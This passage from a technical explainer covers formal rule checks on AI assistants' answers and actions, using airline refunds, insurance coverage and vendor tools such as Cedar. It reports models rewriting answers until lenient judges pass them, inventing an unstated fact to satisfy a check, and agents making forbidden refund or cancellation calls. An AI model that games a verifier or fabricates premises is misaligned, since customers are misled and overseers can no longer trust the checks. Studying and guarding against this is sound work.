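An and colleagues tested rewriting on customer policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the rules. A language model revised each answer that wasn't Valid, using the solver's findings. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% within three rounds. Success depended on what was wrong at the start:

| First verdict | Became Valid within five rounds | Average rounds needed |
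|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| No translations | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| Translation ambiguous | 24.6% | 1.71 |
| Impossible | 0% | – |

Satisfiable answers needed the fewest rounds of rewriting, probably because the two example cases point to the missing condition. Rewording can't fix an Impossible verdict if the contradiction is in the rules or in what the customer wrote. For ambiguous and untranslated answers, An and colleagues found that improving the policy model worked better than rewriting.

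The rule check decided which rewrites were Valid, so these figures don't show how many of them were right. The feedback also makes it easy for a model to invent the missing fact. Given the day-10 case, it can write, "Since you are claiming within 60 days, you are entitled to a refund." The passenger never gave a date, but the rule check accepts "within 60 days" as a premise. A source check might catch the invented fact, because nothing in the clauses supports it.

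### Rewriting until a check approves

Repeated rewriting is much riskier with a lenient check, as An and colleagues' ten-round test on the altered ConditionalQA answers showed. These are the results for all five checks that supplied feedback:

| Check | Passed at first | After one round | After ten rounds | Unanswerable questions passed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's rule check | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
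| Three model judges | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 |
| FACTS Grounding, span-level prompt | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, JSON prompt | 53.6% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 14 |
| One model judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 |

The last three checks passed over 99% of the answers, including every answer to a question that the documents don't settle. To test whether rewriting had improved the answers, the researchers ran other checks on the final versions. The three model judges approved 54.2% of the answers rewritten for the span-level prompt, up from 23.8% of the originals. The rule check approved 9.6%, slightly less than before.

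Simple arithmetic explains much of the danger. If a check passes a wrong answer with probability p, and each rewrite is a fresh wrong answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In An and colleagues' main test, the span-level prompt passed 15.2% of the wrong answers. At that rate, a wrong answer has an 81% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. At the rule check's rate of 1.8%, the chance is 17%. Real rewrites aren't independent, and some fix the error, but a model that receives the check's objections may also learn to avoid them without correcting the answer.

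An organisation should therefore limit the number of rounds and base the final decision on a separate check that has given the model no feedback. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such a limit. It checks a model's reasoning against code written from a policy while the model is still working, and returns "No solution" after five failed corrections. The system raised the share of tasks that a small model completed on a telecoms customer-service test from 32% to 87%.

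### What each component adds

Studies of combined systems often attribute gains to formal rules when the gains come mostly from other components. *VERAFI*, by two AWS researchers, tests a system that answers questions about the filings of four American companies. It adds one component at a time and uses a model to grade the answers.

| Components | Factually correct | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
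| Embedding search | 33.3% | – |
| Plus a reranker | 52.4% | 19.1 |
| Plus a calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% | 38.0 |
| Plus over 80 formal rules in the prompt | 94.7% | 4.3 |

The largest gain came from the tools. A calculator doesn't bring in outside documents, but web search does, so an organisation that allows only approved sources couldn't count on all 38 points. Retrieval found the relevant filings for only about two-thirds of the questions, and the web probably supplied some of what was missing.

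The rules define quantities such as return on assets, which is net income divided by average total assets. The 4.3-point gain from adding them is weak evidence that they help. The search success rates are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test had only 21 questions and the gain was about one answer. No solver checked the results.

Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, ran a much larger test of their system, which helps reviewers decide whether a health insurance plan covers a medical procedure. A search model finds the governing passages in the plan, and GPT-4.1 turns them into if-then rules. GPT-4.1 also describes each procedure by yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is surgical. A rule engine then matches the attributes against the rules, and the reviewer sees which rule applied before making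 the decision.

The test covered 814 procedure codes under seven plans. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with 1 as the best.

| Method | Text supplied | Accuracy | F1 | Running cost for 11,000 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Whole plan | 82% | 0.89 | $38,720 |
| Rules | Passages from an untrained search model | 85% | 0.91 | $22 |
| Rules | Passages from a trained search model | 87% | 0.93 | $22 |
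| GPT-4.1 | Passages from the trained search model | 92% | 0.95 | $9,680 |
| GPT-5-mini | Passages from the trained search model | 94% | 0.96 | $4,840 |

Better search helped both methods. In this system, the rules cost less than the language models but were less accurate when given the same passages. The paper's summary reports a 44% cost reduction and a 4.5% improvement in F1, but the two figures seem to come from different comparisons. The saving matches the comparison with GPT-5-mini, which had the higher F1, and the improvement matches the comparison with GPT-4.1 reading whole plans.

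The $22 figure excludes $2,680 for training the search model and the work of about 20 experts who labelled passages for it. The costs reported for the language models also look too high. At the paper's own prices, $3.52 per code would buy 1.76 million tokens of input, far more than one plan should need.

Pokharel and colleagues traced 73.5% of the rule system's errors to rules that left out the right attribute, and the rest to missing rules. As with the refund policy, the errors came from turning text into rules, not from the rule engine.

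### From statements to actions

If the airline's assistant can also pay refunds, the airline needs to check what it does as well as what it writes. Software can pause the program call that issues a refund, compare its inputs with the rules and the booking record, and let it through only if it complies. This check doesn't need a language model to translate a sentence first. The passenger who overslept and claims that the airline denied her boarding might still get a favourable answer, but the check against the booking record would block the payment.

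Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system of this kind with rules in Datalog. A simplified version of the airline's deadline would be:

```
Deny(a) :- RefundCall(a, booking),
           DaysSinceDeparture(booking, d), d > 60.
```

The system blocks a refund call for a booking whose flight left more than 60 days ago. It also records which messages and search results came before each action, so a rule can require the agent to look up an order before changing it. When the system blocks a call, it returns the reason, and the agent can try something else.

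The researchers tested three models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. The agents had the written policy in their prompts both with and without enforcement.

| | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline tasks completed in all four attempts | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Shop tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
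| Shop tasks completed in all four attempts | 71.9% | 74.6% |

The airline gain came from the tasks in which the system blocked at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, and on the others it stayed at 84.8%. Many of the blocked calls would have cost the company money or annoyed the customer, for example by cancelling an ineligible booking, adding bags nobody had asked for, or sending a refund to the wrong card. Gemini's success on airline tasks, however, fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

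More recent work suggests that enforcement can prevent violations without making agents more successful. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested small models on the same benchmark. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls and guarded agents made none, but task success didn't change significantly.

Some rules still depend on the conversation. Another system named *PolicyGuard*, unrelated to the one that reviews confidentiality agreements, uses a model to read the dialogue and check for steps such as the agent offering insurance and the customer replying. Palumbo and colleagues use simpler tests for some of these steps. Their airline rules require the customer's confirmation before a change, but any earlier confirmation in the conversation counts, even if it was for a different booking.

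Writing the rules remains hard too. *NOMOS* (2026) uses language models to turn written policies into checks on tool calls. Automatic tests found structural defects in 29 of 79 draft airline rules and 7 of 53 draft shop rules. Some of the defective rules required an input that the tool doesn't accept, so they would have blocked every call.

### Refund limits in Cedar

AWS sells this kind of enforcement, with rules written in its Cedar language. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools that evaluates each request before allowing it. The gateway blocks any action that no rule permits, so if someone forgets to write a permission, the result is a refused request rather than an unauthorised payment.

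AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. The core of the rule is:

```
principal.getTag("username") == "John" && context.input.amount < 500
```

The wording allows a refund of exactly $500, but the formula blocks it because `<` means "less than". The mistake is small and safe, since it makes the rule stricter than the policy, but it shows how easily a formal rule can differ from a one-line policy, even in the vendor's own documentation. Testing a refund of exactly $500 would reveal the mistake.

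According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, such a rule can use only the input to the call as context. It can cap the refund amount, but it can't look up when the flight left. If the agent supplies the departure date as an input, the rule tests whatever date the agent wrote, which may have come from the customer. To use the date on record, the refund program itself would have to fetch it from the booking system.

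*LedgerAgent* (2026) checks proposed actions against recorded data. In its example, a customer paid for an order with a gift card and wants the refund on a Mastercard. Software compares the proposed refund destination with the order's payment history and sends the refund call back for correction. The customer then accepts a refund to the gift card.

### Cost, delay and upkeep

Rule checks are cheap. Buliani and colleagues give a price of $0.17 per 1,000 units, each up to 1,000 characters long, and estimate that checking 100,000 answers of 800 characters would cost $13.60 a month. They compare this with $80,000 for employees paid $40 an hour to review the same answers at a rate of 50 an hour.

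That comparison leaves out the answers that don't pass. If 46% end up Valid, as on the six companies' policies after three rounds, 54,000 of the 100,000 answers don't. Having employees review all of those at the same 80 cents each would cost $43,200 a month. Asking customers for missing facts would reduce this, but staff time would still cost far more than the check.

The approved answers also contain some errors. Buliani and colleagues write that over 99% of the answers their system marked Valid in its benchmark were valid. The figure in An and colleagues' paper is 94.4%.

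The two uses of rules differ more in the delay they add. Each check of an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds, so an answer rewritten three times needs four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds in total, plus the time to write each version. Palumbo and colleagues' action check took a median of less than a millisecond because it has no translation step. In the airline and shop tests, their agents took at most about 8% longer per task on average. In a separate test of rules against leaking confidential files, the increase was 35% to 104%, depending on the rules. Extra work after blocked calls contributed to these delays.

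The cost of upkeep is harder to estimate. When the airline changes clause D, someone has to update the document, the formal rules, the tests and any rule on refund payments on the same day. AWS lets customers rerun saved tests after a change, but a test that expects the old deadline needs updating too. One person should be responsible for all four, since they could easily become inconsistent if different employees maintained them.

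### Questions that justify a rule check

A rule check is worth its cost when

$$s\,L \;>\; r\,h+\frac{U}{V}$$

Here s is the share of answers that are wrong and that only the rule check would stop, and L is the average loss from one of them. The rule check holds back a share r of answers, and handling each one costs h. U is the monthly cost of upkeep, and V is the number of questions per month.

If r is 54%, h is €3, s is 1% and U is €2,000, then with 10,000 refund questions a month, the check pays for itself when a wrong answer costs more than about €180. With 200 questions a month, that threshold rises to about €1,160, and having an employee answer them all would cost less than the upkeep alone.

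| Question or request | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| "How do I find my booking number?" | Retrieval and a source check |
| "Am I entitled to a refund?" | Both checks, with facts from the booking record |
| "Is €40 for dinner reasonable?" | An employee |
| "Pay my refund to this card." | Rules on the action, using recorded data |

Rule checks are best suited to common questions with precise, stable rules and expensive wrong answers. If the assistant can act on its own answer by making a payment, the airline should check payments against the rules before it adds checks on answers. Payment checks are faster, rely on better data, and can block a wrong payment even when the answer was wrong. They can't undo a promise the customer has already read, which the company may have to honour, as Air Canada found.
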